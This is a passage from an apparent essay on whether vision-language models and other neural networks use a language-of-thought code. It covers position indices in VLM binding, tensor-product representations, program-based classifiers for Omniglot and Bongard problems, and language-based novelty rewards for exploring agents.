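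Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, tested which kind of code Qwen2.5-VL uses. They showed it coloured letters one at a time and compared the embeddings. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had fairly similar embeddings, whereas with separate codes a red L would be no more similar to a red T than to a green T. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern that reused codes would produce, and at 0.63 with the pattern for separate codes.

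When the model searched for a particular letter among many, such as a green T, its attention went mostly to wrong letters that shared the target's colour or shape. People make similar mistakes when they judge a scene very quickly. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) found that conditions that interfere with binding in people have similar effects on VLMs. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), current models are noticeably less accurate in scenes with several objects, especially if the objects are crowded or share features.

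Given more time, people avoid these mistakes by attending to one object at a time. Haputhanthri and colleagues trained VLMs to do something similar by writing down each object's coordinates, shape and colour before answering. A model trained this way on pictures of up to 10 objects could also count 11 to 15, while accuracy on the larger counts fell to 0% for a model trained to give the number straight away. The written list is a simple public notation with a fixed place for each property. The result shows that writing out explicit structure helps a model, but leaves open whether the model has anything like that structure inside.

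### First a place, then a colour

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, looked for such a structure inside Qwen2-VL-7B, an open VLM. They gave it a picture of several coloured shapes and an unfinished caption that described all but one. For a picture of a red square and a blue circle, the caption might be "This is an image with a red square and a", and the model should continue with "blue circle". To do this, the model has to work out which object the caption leaves out and then find its features.

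In one experiment, the picture contained six objects and the caption described five. Assouel and colleagues recorded the model's vector at the last word of the caption in every layer. Around layers 19 and 20, the vectors clustered by the location of the object the caption left out. In layers 23 to 27, they clustered by its colour and shape. The model thus seemed to find the location first and then use it to look up the features, much as a computer uses an address to look up what is stored there. The researchers call the representation of the location a position ID, or index.

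To test this, they intervened on the model's attention heads, which move information between parts of the input. For the word the model is processing, each head compares a vector called a query with a vector called a key from every earlier word and image patch. It then copies information mainly from the words and patches whose keys best match the query.

Suppose the red square is on the left and the blue circle on the right. The researchers ran the model on a second picture with the two swapped, and transplanted a head's output from that run into the run on the first picture. The caption was the same, so the missing object was still the blue circle, but in the second picture it was on the left. If the head's output encodes "left", the transplant should make the model select the object on the left of the first picture and answer "red". If it encodes "blue", the answer should not change.

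The causal mediation score measures how far the transplant moves the model towards the expected answer:

$$s = \big(M(c^*)[a^*] - M(c^*)[a]\big) - \big(M(c)[a^*] - M(c)[a]\big)$$

Here $M(c)[a]$ is the model's score for answer *a* on the original input *c*, and $c^*$ is the same input with the transplant. The original answer is *a* ("blue"), and $a^*$ is the answer the hypothesis predicts ("red"). If the model scores "blue" 8 and "red" 3 before the transplant, and 5 and 7 after it, *s* is (7 − 5) − (3 − 8), or 7. A head with no influence on the choice would score 0.

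The heads with high scores were mostly in layers 18 to 21. For the second step, the researchers used a picture with the same red square but a green triangle in place of the blue circle. The missing object was now in the same position in both pictures, so only a head that carried the object's features should push the answer towards "green". The heads that did this were mostly in layers 21 to 27.

### Swapping two addresses

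If the later heads find an object by its index, giving one object another's index should make the model report the wrong colour. Assouel and colleagues tested this with four objects in a two-by-two grid and a sentence such as "In this image, the color of the square is". For two positions *A* and *B*, they calculated the average difference between the keys of the image patches there:

$$D_{A \to B} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[k_B(x) - k_A(x)\right]$$

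where $k_A(x)$ is the average key of the patches at *A* in picture *x*. The average covers many pictures with different objects in each place, so it should mostly leave out particular colours and shapes and keep the difference between the places. The researchers then changed the keys of the two objects:

$$K'_A = K_A + D_{A \to B}, \qquad K'_B = K_B - D_{A \to B}$$

If the part of a key that encodes place is (1, 0) at *A* and (0, 1) at *B*, the difference is (−1, 1), and adding it to the first key gives (0, 1). A head searching for *A* will now find the patches at *B*, while the colours stay where they were.

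When the researchers made this change in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the other object 93–99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The change was far less effective in the layers before 21 or in all layers at once. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the hypothesis predicted which wrong answer the model would give.

Researchers had already found similar mechanisms in models without vision. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt described "binding IDs", vectors that language models use to track which attribute belongs to which entity in a text. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) found that such models turn words into abstract variables, operate on them, and turn the results back into words.

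### When the index is unclear

Assouel and colleagues also found that the indices were less distinct in pictures whose objects shared many colours and shapes, which are the pictures that cause most binding errors. To see whether this was a cause of the errors, they replaced the model's vector at the last word, in layer 18, with an average taken from easier pictures in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy on the missing object was as follows:

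| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, vector replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, which shows that many errors arise because the model does not reliably locate the object. The researchers had to know where the missing object was to choose the right average, so the method helps diagnose these errors but is not a way to fix them.

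The result also complicates the comparison with a computer's memory, where an address does not become less precise because neighbouring cells contain similar data. If the indices are independent of content, it is odd that similar content blurs them. One possible explanation is that the model must first match the objects named in the caption to places in the picture, which is harder when several objects are red. Assouel and colleagues found signs of such a matching stage in layers 5 to 15, but they say the cause of the blurring remains unclear.

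### Two sources of position

Assouel's team studied only one model and did not establish where its indices come from. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found the same two steps in five VLMs from three families and traced the position information to two sources.

The model's information about where objects are comes mainly from the vision encoder. Cui and colleagues trained linear probes to tell from an object's vectors whether it was first, second or third in a row or column of three. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. They also classified the empty background in consistent strips, so a patch above or below the left-hand object counted as "left" too. Swapping the vectors of the left and right objects did not reliably change the model's answer, but swapping the whole strips made it name the object on the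 wrong side.

The language model is the second source of position information. The researchers removed the position information from the image's vectors by replacing each square's vectors with those of a same-coloured square shown alone in the middle of a picture, and the background's vectors with those of an empty image. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. The language model had built its own position information in its middle layers. This information was attached to the objects rather than spread over the background, and it mostly encoded where the objects were relative to each other.

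Cui and colleagues then tried strengthening the encoder's signal in ordinary photographs. They added the directions the probes had learnt to every image vector and asked the models questions such as whether one object was to the left or right of another. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% for a small Gemma model and from 60% to 82% for a small Qwen model. The change corrected 40.2% and 54.5% of their errors, while random directions corrected 9.6% and 13.1%. The researchers chose the strength separately for each image, which favours the method, but the gains persisted when they chose it on one set of images and tested it on another.

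Directions learnt from left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, nearly as many as the 35% corrected by directions learnt for above and below. Cui and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared code for order, but adding the directions might instead make the model rely more on layout in general. The researchers added them to every part of the image, so they contained no information about where anything was in a particular photograph.

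The vision stream may do more than record positions. *Language Elicits Emergent Symbol Processing in Vision Foundation Models* reports that a vision transformer trained with language as an additional input developed its own staged process, first binding features together and then locating the object in question.

### How language-like is an index?

Role-filler independence has the best support of the six properties that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues list. The index for a place stays the same whichever object is there, and an object keeps its colour when researchers change its index. The index also determines which features the model combines in its answers, whereas the kind of mark that Song's team found need not do so.

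The evidence for discrete constituents is weaker. The objects were on a grid, so a coordinate that varied smoothly across the picture would also have produced a few distinct vectors. The strips that Cui and colleagues found look more like map coordinates than words, and a map's locations also stay fixed when the things at them change. The language model's backup signal is a better candidate for a symbol because it is attached to objects. But the experiments used still pictures, so they didn't test whether the signal stays with an object as it moves, as object files do in human vision.

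Looking up "blue" at a place is a little like applying a predicate to "that", but a model could do it without representing a complete proposition. An index for a place also has no abstract content. The experiments did not test for logical operators or inference.

These were not classification tasks either. A model describing six coloured shapes has to track each one separately, but it may not need an index to name the only bird in a photograph. Indices could still help it classify birds that differ in which part has which colour.

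### Implementing symbols or replacing them

Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network might *implement* a symbol system, roughly as electronic circuits implement a computer program. They thought the network would then explain how the symbols were built but would not replace them in a theory of thinking. The best recent evidence for implementation comes from work on text. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether a formula that co-author Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 describes the vectors inside ordinary networks.

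The formula gives a vector to each filler, such as "cats", and to each role, such as subject. It multiplies every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector, an operation called the tensor product, and adds up the results. Let "cats" be (2, 1), "dogs" (1, 3), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\otimes\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

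The first column is the subject and the second is the object. For "dogs chase cats" the columns change places, whereas simply adding the two animals' vectors gives (3, 4) both times. In general, the vector for a structure is

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are the fillers and their roles, and *W* and *b* stretch, turn and shift the result. The columns are then no longer visible in the numbers, but a network can still recover them.

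When McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to a network's vectors and replaced the vectors with the formula's output, the network's behaviour hardly changed. They found this kind of structure in small networks and in seven large language models, and studied one of the large ones closely on arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they edited the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" to move "clever" from the subject to the object, the network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as their subject still worked for such sentences.

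This answers much of Fodor and McLaughlin's complaint that networks do not respond to real constituents. The parts are not literally present in the vector, but the network's later steps depend on them. By Aydede's standard, that could count as manipulating mentalese. However, the formula replaces only the vectors. The network's own layers still do the rest of the computation, which might not consist of applying rules to symbols. The experiments used text and lists, so they do not show that a VLM represents a picture this way.

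Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, accepts a language of thought but rejects Fodor's version, which he calls Classical LOT. Classical LOT requires digital symbols, which belong to a limited number of clearly separate types and form strings. Nonclassical LOT keeps the language-like structure but drops the digital code. Piccinini argues that the classical version cannot be true of brains, because the features of nerve signals that matter, their frequency and timing, vary by degrees.

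A defender of Fodor might reply that nerve cells merely implement the symbols, so their details are irrelevant. Piccinini answers that a system can run digital programs only if its parts form a suitable architecture, and that only a study of the brain can show whether they do. Two anonymous readers objected that a graded network could act as a "virtual machine" that handles discrete symbols. He replies that virtual machines are themselves stored digital programs and therefore need the architecture in dispute. This reply works against virtual machines in the engineer's sense, but less well against the looser idea that large groups of cells settle into discrete states. Against that idea, he relies on evidence that groups of cells are graded too.

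Piccinini counts large language models as nonclassical because they calculate with continuous values. They run on digital computers, but the digits encode the numbers in their vectors, not words of mentalese. He thinks they support a nonclassical language of thought to the extent that their states mirror the structure of language, which is roughly what McCoy and colleagues found. Position indices would impress him less, because he holds that binding properties to objects does not require a language-like format. In his view, even all six properties together would not make a system language-like. It must at least have parts that work as subjects and predicates, combine them into simple sentences, and combine those into complex ones.

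In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that people's ability to combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from a few examples no longer shows that the steps of human thinking are symbolic. Researchers used to infer from these abilities that the mind works with symbols, but neural networks now do much the same. For example, about 67% of the sentences produced by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure found in no sentence of its training data.

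They still see a use for symbols in describing the problem a mind has to solve. Logic can specify which conclusions follow from a set of premises, even if the mind reaches them by other means. They also point out that successful networks learn from text, code and mathematics, all of which come from symbolic systems. They mention VLMs' binding errors among the remaining gaps.

The argument by Griffiths and colleagues weakens the case that minds contain symbols, but it does not show that they contain none. If successful networks contain symbols, their success would be no reason to doubt that minds do too. Griffiths and colleagues recognise this and call for more research on the mechanisms inside networks. Two of them have done such research. Taylor Webb co-wrote the study of position indices, and Thomas McCoy led the work on tensor products.

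Roskies and Allen (2023), in *Language-of-thought hypothesis*, suggest treating the hypothesis as a source of models that are always wrong but sometimes useful. They compare it to Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, which can describe how people learn although few scientists think the brain calculates with it. On this view, "the model looks up the colour at position *B*" can be a good summary of what a VLM does even if it leaves out much detail. The summary predicted the effects of swapping keys very well. It is less helpful in crowded scenes, where similar objects interfere with each other and correcting the index removes only half of the extra errors.

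### Experiments that could decide

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If having a language of thought just means having the six properties, any network that has them has a language of thought, and implementing them in a network is compatible with the hypothesis. If the properties are only symptoms of an underlying mechanism, defenders of the hypothesis have to say what that mechanism is before anyone can look for it in a network.

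Other parts can be tested. Researchers could move an object gradually from one place to another and measure its index. A discrete symbol should stay the same until it changes abruptly, whereas a coordinate should change smoothly. Researchers would have to examine the vectors rather than the model's answers, because attention can turn a small difference between keys into a clear choice.

Researchers could also transplant an index taken from a colour question into a task that involves counting, comparing or negation. If the same index worked in all of them, it would look more like a symbol that the model can use in inference, whereas needing a different index for each task would weaken the case for a general inner language. Researchers could also apply McCoy's method to pictures, to test whether a formula fitted without any purple stars could still predict the vector for one.

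Studying models trained only on images would help to separate an inner format from knowledge learnt from text. Cui and colleagues found that most of the position information comes from the vision encoder, so researchers could look for the same strips in a self-supervised model such as DINO. If the strips appeared there, captions could not be their source.

Researchers could test whether indices matter for classification by disabling the heads that compute them and having the VLM name birds. If it could still distinguish goldfinches from siskins but no longer identify which of two birds had the black cap, the indices would be useful for describing scenes and unnecessary for naming what is in them.

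## Visual categories defined by symbolic programs

VLMs develop position indices during training, and it is unclear how language-like these indices are. Some researchers avoid that uncertainty by designing the inner code themselves, choosing its symbols and the rules for combining them. They then test how well a system that uses the code learns visual categories from a few examples.

### Short rules and few examples

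Much of this work uses a probabilistic language of thought. Each category is an expression in the code, and learning means working out which expression the examples support. A grammar generates the candidates, and Bayes' rule weighs them. For a rule *R* and examples *E*,

$$P(R \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(E \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

Here $P(R)$ is the prior, the rule's probability before the learner has any examples. The likelihood $P(E \mid R)$ is the probability of getting these examples if the rule is right. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood for every rule, so that the rules' probabilities given the examples sum to 1.

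Suppose the code has six symbols: red, blue, green, square, circle and triangle. A coin toss decides whether a rule has one symbol or two joined by AND, and each symbol is chosen at random, with all six equally likely. The rule "red" then has a prior of 1/2 × 1/6, or 1/12, while "red AND square" has 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/72. The shorter rule starts out six times as probable because it requires choosing one fewer symbol.

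The learner now gets one example of the category, a red square. Suppose examples come at random from the combinations of three colours and three shapes that the rule allows. A red square then has a probability of 1/3 under "red" and 1 under "red AND square". Between these two rules, the odds in favour of "red" fall from 6:1 to 2:1, which gives "red" a probability of 67%. After three red squares, the likelihood under "red" is only 1/27, so the odds fall to 2:9 and "red AND square" has a probability of 82%. If the third example had been a red circle, the likelihood under "red AND square" would have been zero.

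This is a statistical version of the guessing and checking in Fodor's account of concept learning. As in that account, the learner can only choose among rules that the code could already express.

### Learning a character from one drawing

The best-known classifier of this kind dates from 2015 and recognises handwritten characters. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, represented each character as a program for drawing it. A program contains strokes, which consist of smaller pen movements, and relations that determine where each stroke begins, such as at the end of an earlier one. For a character's program $\psi$, one particular drawing of it $\theta$ and the resulting image *I*, the model multiplies three probabilities:

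$$P(\psi, \theta, I) = P(\psi)\,P(\theta \mid \psi)\,P(I \mid \theta)$$

The first is the prior probability of the program. The second allows for variation in the pen's path from one drawing to the next, and the third accounts for how that path is turned into pixels. To classify a new image, the model finds the most promising programs for the single example it has, adjusts them to fit the new image and scores how well they explain it.

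Lake and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems. On each trial, a person or a model received one character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The models had already trained on 30 other alphabets. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

| Classifier | Errors |
|---|---|
| People | 4.5% |
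| Stroke programs | 3.3% |
| Neural network designed for one-example comparison | 8.0% |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% |
| Stroke programs limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |
| Direct comparison of the two images | 38.8% |

When trained on only five alphabets, the stroke programs still had an error rate of about 4%, while the convolutional network's rose to 22–24%. The programs could also draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell these from people's drawings were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

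Classification was much worse with the one-stroke version. This is the kind of ablation needed to test the claim about inner format, but it compares a code that has parts with one that has almost none, so it can't show that the parts need to combine as they do in a language. The main comparison with networks was also uneven, because the stroke model had learnt from recordings of people's pen movements as well as from images, while the networks had only the images.

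Networks later did better than people at the same task, but with different training. *The Omniglot challenge* (2019) reports that a newer network had an error rate of 13.7% under the original conditions and about 30% when trained on five alphabets. Another network reached 1.5% after its designers quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating them, and stretched and shifted the images. Lake and his colleagues object that most people know only one or a few alphabets. That is a fair point about human learning, but for an engineer the result means that a lot of varied data can replace the hand-built structure.

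Training can also bias a network toward certain kinds of rule. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues discuss meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning tasks to get better at learning new ones. If a symbolic system generates the tasks, the network can acquire that system's biases. In one case, a network trained this way could learn new formal languages from a few examples. It had no built-in grammar, although someone had to write the symbolic system that generated its training tasks.

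### Finding the odd quadrilateral

A model can match people's error rate without working the way people do. In *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (2021), Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues looked for more specific evidence of a symbolic code. Participants saw six quadrilaterals and picked the one that differed. That one always had a single corner out of place, by the same amount whatever the shape.

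People found the odd shape in a group much more easily when the other shapes were squares or rectangles than when the shapes were irregular. French adults, French kindergartners and Himba adults in Namibia without formal education all showed this effect. Baboons also learnt the task, but regular shapes gave them no advantage, even after extensive training. Convolutional networks predicted the baboons' results well. To account for the human results, the researchers needed a model with symbols for properties such as right angles, parallel sides and symmetry.

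In a further 2022 study, Sablé-Meyer and others proposed a small programming language for drawing shapes, with commands for repeating and combining lines. The length of the shortest program for a shape predicted how hard people found it to remember. The prior in a probabilistic language of thought rests on the similar idea that simple things have short descriptions.

The baboon results show that an animal can learn to compare shapes without much sensitivity to their regularity, but they are weaker evidence that this sensitivity requires symbols. In 2024 Declan Campbell and colleagues reported that large pretrained networks process geometric shapes in a more human-like way than earlier networks did. The original mismatch between networks and people may therefore have come partly from the networks Sablé-Meyer's team used.

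### A language for Bongard problems

The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised 100 puzzles in which relations between objects matter more. Each puzzle has six simple black-and-white pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to state what separates the two sides. In one puzzle, every picture on the left has more solid figures than outlined ones, while the figures' shapes, sizes and positions vary.

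Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel (2018), in *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning*, wrote a formal language for such rules. Image-processing software first picks out the separate figures in each picture and measures properties such as size, position and number of corners. The grammar then combines symbols for these into sentences such as this:

> LEFT: >(SOLID(FIGURES), OUTLINE(FIGURES))

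FIGURES stands for all the figures in a picture, SOLID selects the filled ones, and OUTLINE selects the hollow ones. The sentence solves the puzzle if the filled figures outnumber the hollow ones in every picture on the left and in none on the right.

The prior again favours short sentences, and also sentences that reuse the same operations. The likelihood is simpler than in the red-square example. It is 1 if the sentence fits all twelve pictures and 0 otherwise, because Bongard chose his pictures deliberately rather than at random. Depeweg and colleagues also assumed that he would illustrate whatever his rule mentioned, so their program discarded any sentence about triangles if no picture contained a triangle. They write that they could not get the system to work without such shortcuts.

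The three researchers tried the program on only 39 of the 100 problems. They left out those that needed advanced image processing or knowledge of the world, and those whose solutions their language couldn't express. They agreed that the program found reasonable solutions to 35 of the 39. For the other four, it found the intended rule but gave a higher probability to a shorter one.

Depeweg and colleagues also tried an ordinary classifier, a decision tree, which sorts items by a series of yes-or-no tests. They gave it measurements such as the area and perimeter of each figure, and it had trouble with so few examples. On a problem about figures nested inside other nested figures, it separated the two sides by accidental differences in perimeter. The formal language has a symbol for "inside", which makes the intended rule short, but the decision tree had no measurement of what was inside what.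 The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from grammar and how much from having the right feature.

Even a code designed for relations can fail to record which objects are related. To speed up the search, Depeweg and colleagues treated "inside" as a property of one object instead of a relation between two. For a problem with a triangle inside a circle, their program could find that a triangle was inside something and that a circle contained something, but it could not express that the triangle was inside the circle.

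### Vision-language models on the same puzzles

VLMs have to find the rule without special symbols from a designer. *Bongard in Wonderland* (Wüst, Woydt and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on all 100 problems and compared them with 20 people. The best model, OpenAI's o1, solved 43. The best person solved 68, and the average was about 47. The project page later added two newer OpenAI models, o3, which solved 53, and GPT-5, which solved 64, well above the human average.

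The two newer models still failed on a problem where the figure is on the right in one set of pictures and on the left in the other. Depeweg's program solves it easily because its language has a symbol for horizontal position. *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents the same kinds of concepts in real-world images and concludes that the artificial style of the drawings is not what makes the problems hard for VLMs.

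A model that can state a rule can't necessarily use it. Wüst and colleagues also told the models what separated the two sides and asked them to sort the pictures one by one. No model sorted all twelve correctly on more than 30 problems. o1 solved 44 problems in at least two of three attempts, but it passed both this sorting test and a test of proposing possible rules on only 14 of them. A VLM's sorting may not match the rule it states, because the words in its answer need not control how it judges each picture. Depeweg's program uses the sentence itself to sort the pictures, so its sorting always matches the stated rule.

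In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed rules in English and wrote Python programs to check them against the pictures. Some programs contained an adjustable number, such as the threshold for counting a shape as elongated, and a separate procedure found the value that best fitted the examples. When no program worked well enough, Claude judged the pictures by reasoning in words.

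With the correct rule supplied, Claude sorted new pictures with these accuracies:

| Method | All problems | Spatial problems | Conceptual problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in words | 83.5% | 74.4% | 90.4% |
| Programs | 82.1% | 79.2% | 85.8% |
| Both | 86.5% | 81.5% | 91.9% |

Programs helped with exact spatial comparisons, and words helped with familiar concepts that are hard to define in code. Claude solved 44 problems by itself and 51 with the combined system when it also had to find the rules. The combined system chose among several rules that Claude had suggested, so having more candidates may explain part of this gain. GPT-4o scored 72.7% with programs and 77.5% with words, so the benefit of programs depends on how well a model writes them.

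Bongard's problems have been in print for over fifty years, so their solutions may have been in models' training data. Langenfeld and colleagues checked for this by swapping the two sides of the problems, which barely changed Claude's accuracy. But they did this in the sorting test, where Claude already had the rule, so the result is weak evidence about whether it had memorized the solutions.

*RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) reduced this risk by generating more than 100,000 new problems. On the main test set, OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol chose the right rule from a list 68.8% of the time, but stated it correctly in its own words only 21.3% of the time. On problems whose rules combined two conditions, the figures were 84.1% and 5.3%. A small language model judged the written answers and agreed with people in 94% of a sample, so a figure as low as 5.3% is uncertain. However, the gap between choosing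 a rule and stating one is much too large for judging errors to explain.

GPT-6-Sol had far less trouble drawing scenes from a rule than inferring a rule from twelve pictures. When it received a rule in words and instructions for a drawing program, about 85% of the scenes its code produced on the main set followed the rule, as did 83% for combined rules, so it could evidently express the rules as programs.

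Learning to write such programs might make that step easier. Xu and colleagues trained a small model called UniLIP to recognise rules in pictures, with and without additional training in writing programs. The additional training raised the share of unfamiliar combined rules it could state from 8.2% to 16.8%. Three other small models that received both kinds of training stayed below 2%, so practice in writing programs doesn't reliably help a model put into words what a set of pictures has in common.

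### Who chooses the symbols?

A probabilistic language of thought depends heavily on which symbols count as simple. Suppose the code in the red-square example had a seventh symbol, "miv", that meant red square. "Red" and "miv" would then have the same prior, and after a single red square "miv" would be three times as probable as "red". The learner would now prefer the narrower category, even with the same examples and Bayes' rule. A designer therefore partly decides what the system will learn from a few examples by choosing its symbols.

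Depeweg and colleagues acknowledge that they gave their language the symbol SOLID because many Bongard problems need it, although a longer expression about how dark a figure is would have the same meaning. They argue that adults already have such concepts and that the puzzles test how people combine them. They also suggest that a system could learn to replace expressions it often uses with single symbols. Lake's model comes closer to this, since it learnt its stock of pen movements from data. Its designers still decided that a character consists of strokes and relations between them, which describes handwriting very well but is of little use for recognising birds.

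These systems also need a way to turn images into symbols. An earlier program solved 41 Bongard problems, more than Depeweg's, but its designers had translated the pictures into logical formulas by hand. Depeweg's program does this itself for clean drawings, where finding a figure mostly means finding a connected patch of black. It still makes mistakes. In one problem it treats a row of touching circles as a single object, and so reaches an acceptable rule for the wrong reason. The researchers left out a problem about the letter A because their software couldn't recognise letters in different fonts. Langenfeld's system, which can rely on Claude's vision, solved that problem.

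The evidence for structured codes is therefore strongest where examples are few, the parts are easy to find and the category depends on how the parts are arranged. Sorting photographs of birds into species usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions. A program could distinguish a goldfinch from a yellow-headed blackbird by specifying which part of the bird is black and which is yellow, but a vision encoder or some other component would first have to find the bird, its head and its body in the photograph and identify their colours. To distinguish a goldfinch from a siskin, which is also a small, yellowish finch, that component would also have to detect fine differences in their markings, which would leave little of the classification for the program to do.

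## Language as a guide for agents that explore

In *Toward biologically plausible artificial vision* (2023), a commentary on the article by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, Westfall argues that sorting photographs may be a poor test of what language-like representations are good for. Vision evolved to help animals find things, learn new behaviour and pursue goals while their surroundings change. An agent learning to navigate a simulated three-dimensional world faces a problem closer to that of animals than an image classifier does. According to Westfall, language-like representations help such agents explore, learn new tasks faster and even classify images. He takes this as indirect support for a language of thought in human vision.

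### Rewarding an agent for finding something new

These agents use reinforcement learning: they try actions, and training makes the ones that lead to a reward more likely. If the only reward comes at the end of a long task, an agent that starts by acting at random may never get it. Researchers therefore often add a reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent. The total reward at time *t* is

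$$r_t = r_t^{e} + \beta r_t^{i}$$

where $r_t^{e}$ is the reward for the task, $r_t^{i}$ is the reward for novelty and $\beta$ sets how much novelty counts.

The hard part is deciding what counts as new. In a three-dimensional world, almost every step produces an image the agent has never seen before, so it could earn novelty rewards by looking at one corner from many angles. It could also earn them by watching static on a television, since no two frames are the same. Tam, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Exploration from Language Abstractions and Pretrained Representations*, point out that a person would describe all those frames as "a TV with no signal". If novelty depended on the description, the agent would soon stop earning rewards for watching.

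Part of their work builds on a method that Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Never Give Up*. It stores embeddings of what the agent has seen during the current attempt, or episode, and compares each new view with them:

$$r_t^{i} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_{f_j \in N_k} K(f(x_t), f_j)} + c}, \qquad K(a,b) = \frac{\epsilon}{d(a,b)^2/d_m^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $f(x_t)$ is the embedding of the new view, $N_k$ contains the *k* most similar stored embeddings, and *d* is the distance between two embeddings. The term $d_m^2$ is a running average of squared distances to near neighbours, and *c* and $\epsilon$ are both 0.001. If only the nearest neighbour counts, an exact repeat earns a reward of about 1. A teddy bear seen from a new angle, with a squared distance one hundredth of the average, earns 3.3. A first view of a bathtub, with a squared distance equal to the average,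 earns 30.7.

The embedding therefore determines what the agent will look for. In the original method, *f* comes from a network that learns to infer which action the agent took between two views. Such a network can ignore static on a television, which the agent doesn't control, but it must encode changes of viewpoint to detect that the agent turned left. Tam and colleagues replaced *f* with a frozen encoder from a contrastive image-text model. People tend to describe a bathtub much the same way from any angle, so this encoder should give different views of it similar embeddings.

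### A house and a city

In one version, the simulator generated a caption for each view, such as "You are holding a helicopter. You can see a bed.", and a text encoder embedded it. In another, the image encoder embedded the view directly, without a caption. Both versions used the embeddings only to calculate the reward. The network that chose the agent's actions learnt to process images from scratch and never received the captions or the embeddings.

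In one test world, a house, the agent had to lift an object, put an object on a bed or tray, or find a toy hidden in one of several rooms. The new embeddings improved sample efficiency, a measure of how little practice an agent needs, by 50–70% for lifting and putting and by 18–38% for finding.

The other world was a city in which the agent had nothing to do but explore. Tam and colleagues divided the map into 1,024 squares, some of them unreachable, and counted how many the agent visited in one episode:

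| What the novelty reward was based on | Squares visited |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random actions) | 60 |
| Embeddings from the original method | 83 |
| Embeddings from an ImageNet classifier | 111 |
| Image embeddings from contrastive models | 153–162 |
| Text embeddings of the simulator's captions | 225–241 |
| The agent's exact coordinates | 346 |
| The square the agent was in | 539 |

Image embeddings from contrastive models almost doubled the original method's coverage. The ImageNet classifier, which was trained on category labels without captions, achieved more than a third of that gain. CLIP had also trained on far more images, so the rest of the gain may come from its captions or from the additional images. A self-supervised model trained on CLIP's images would have been a better control. The two rewards based directly on the agent's location worked best because map coverage depends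 only on location. In the house, the ImageNet embeddings helped somewhat with lifting and putting but made exploration worse when the agent had to find a toy.

Westfall writes that language helps most with tasks that involve relations between objects, such as putting something on a bed. A test of another novelty method gives this some support. An agent rewarded for new captions learnt to lift objects 33% faster than one rewarded for new images, and it had solved the putting task by the time the other agent began to make progress on it. However, putting an object somewhere also takes more steps than lifting it, so good exploration would matter more even if relations made no difference. The example captions that Tam and colleagues give from the house list what is in view and what the agent is holding, but not which object is on which, so it is doubtful that the agents benefited from representing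 that relation.

### Categories with and without words

Language might help an agent explore simply by dividing the world into fewer situations. To test this, Tam and colleagues trained a network to predict the simulator's captions and rewarded the agent for views that the network captioned badly. In a control version, they grouped views by arbitrary visual features and gave each group a caption that need not match its contents, keeping each caption about as common as before. With these captions, the agent still learnt to lift objects faster than one rewarded for new images, but it failed at the putting and finding tasks. Having few categories was evidently not enough. They also had to fit what was in the world, although an arbitrary number could mark each category just as well as a sentence.

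Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, tried using numbers. They worked with 13 tasks in two-dimensional games, where the agent receives a grid of codes for objects instead of an image. Westfall cites their results, but they are about exploration and not about vision. The games also produce messages, such as "you kill the minotaur!" One of the researchers' methods, L-NovelD, adds a reward for new messages to an existing reward for new states of the game:

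$$r_t^{i} = r_t^{\text{state}} + \lambda \max\big(N(\ell_t) - \alpha N(\ell_{t-1}),\, 0\big)$$

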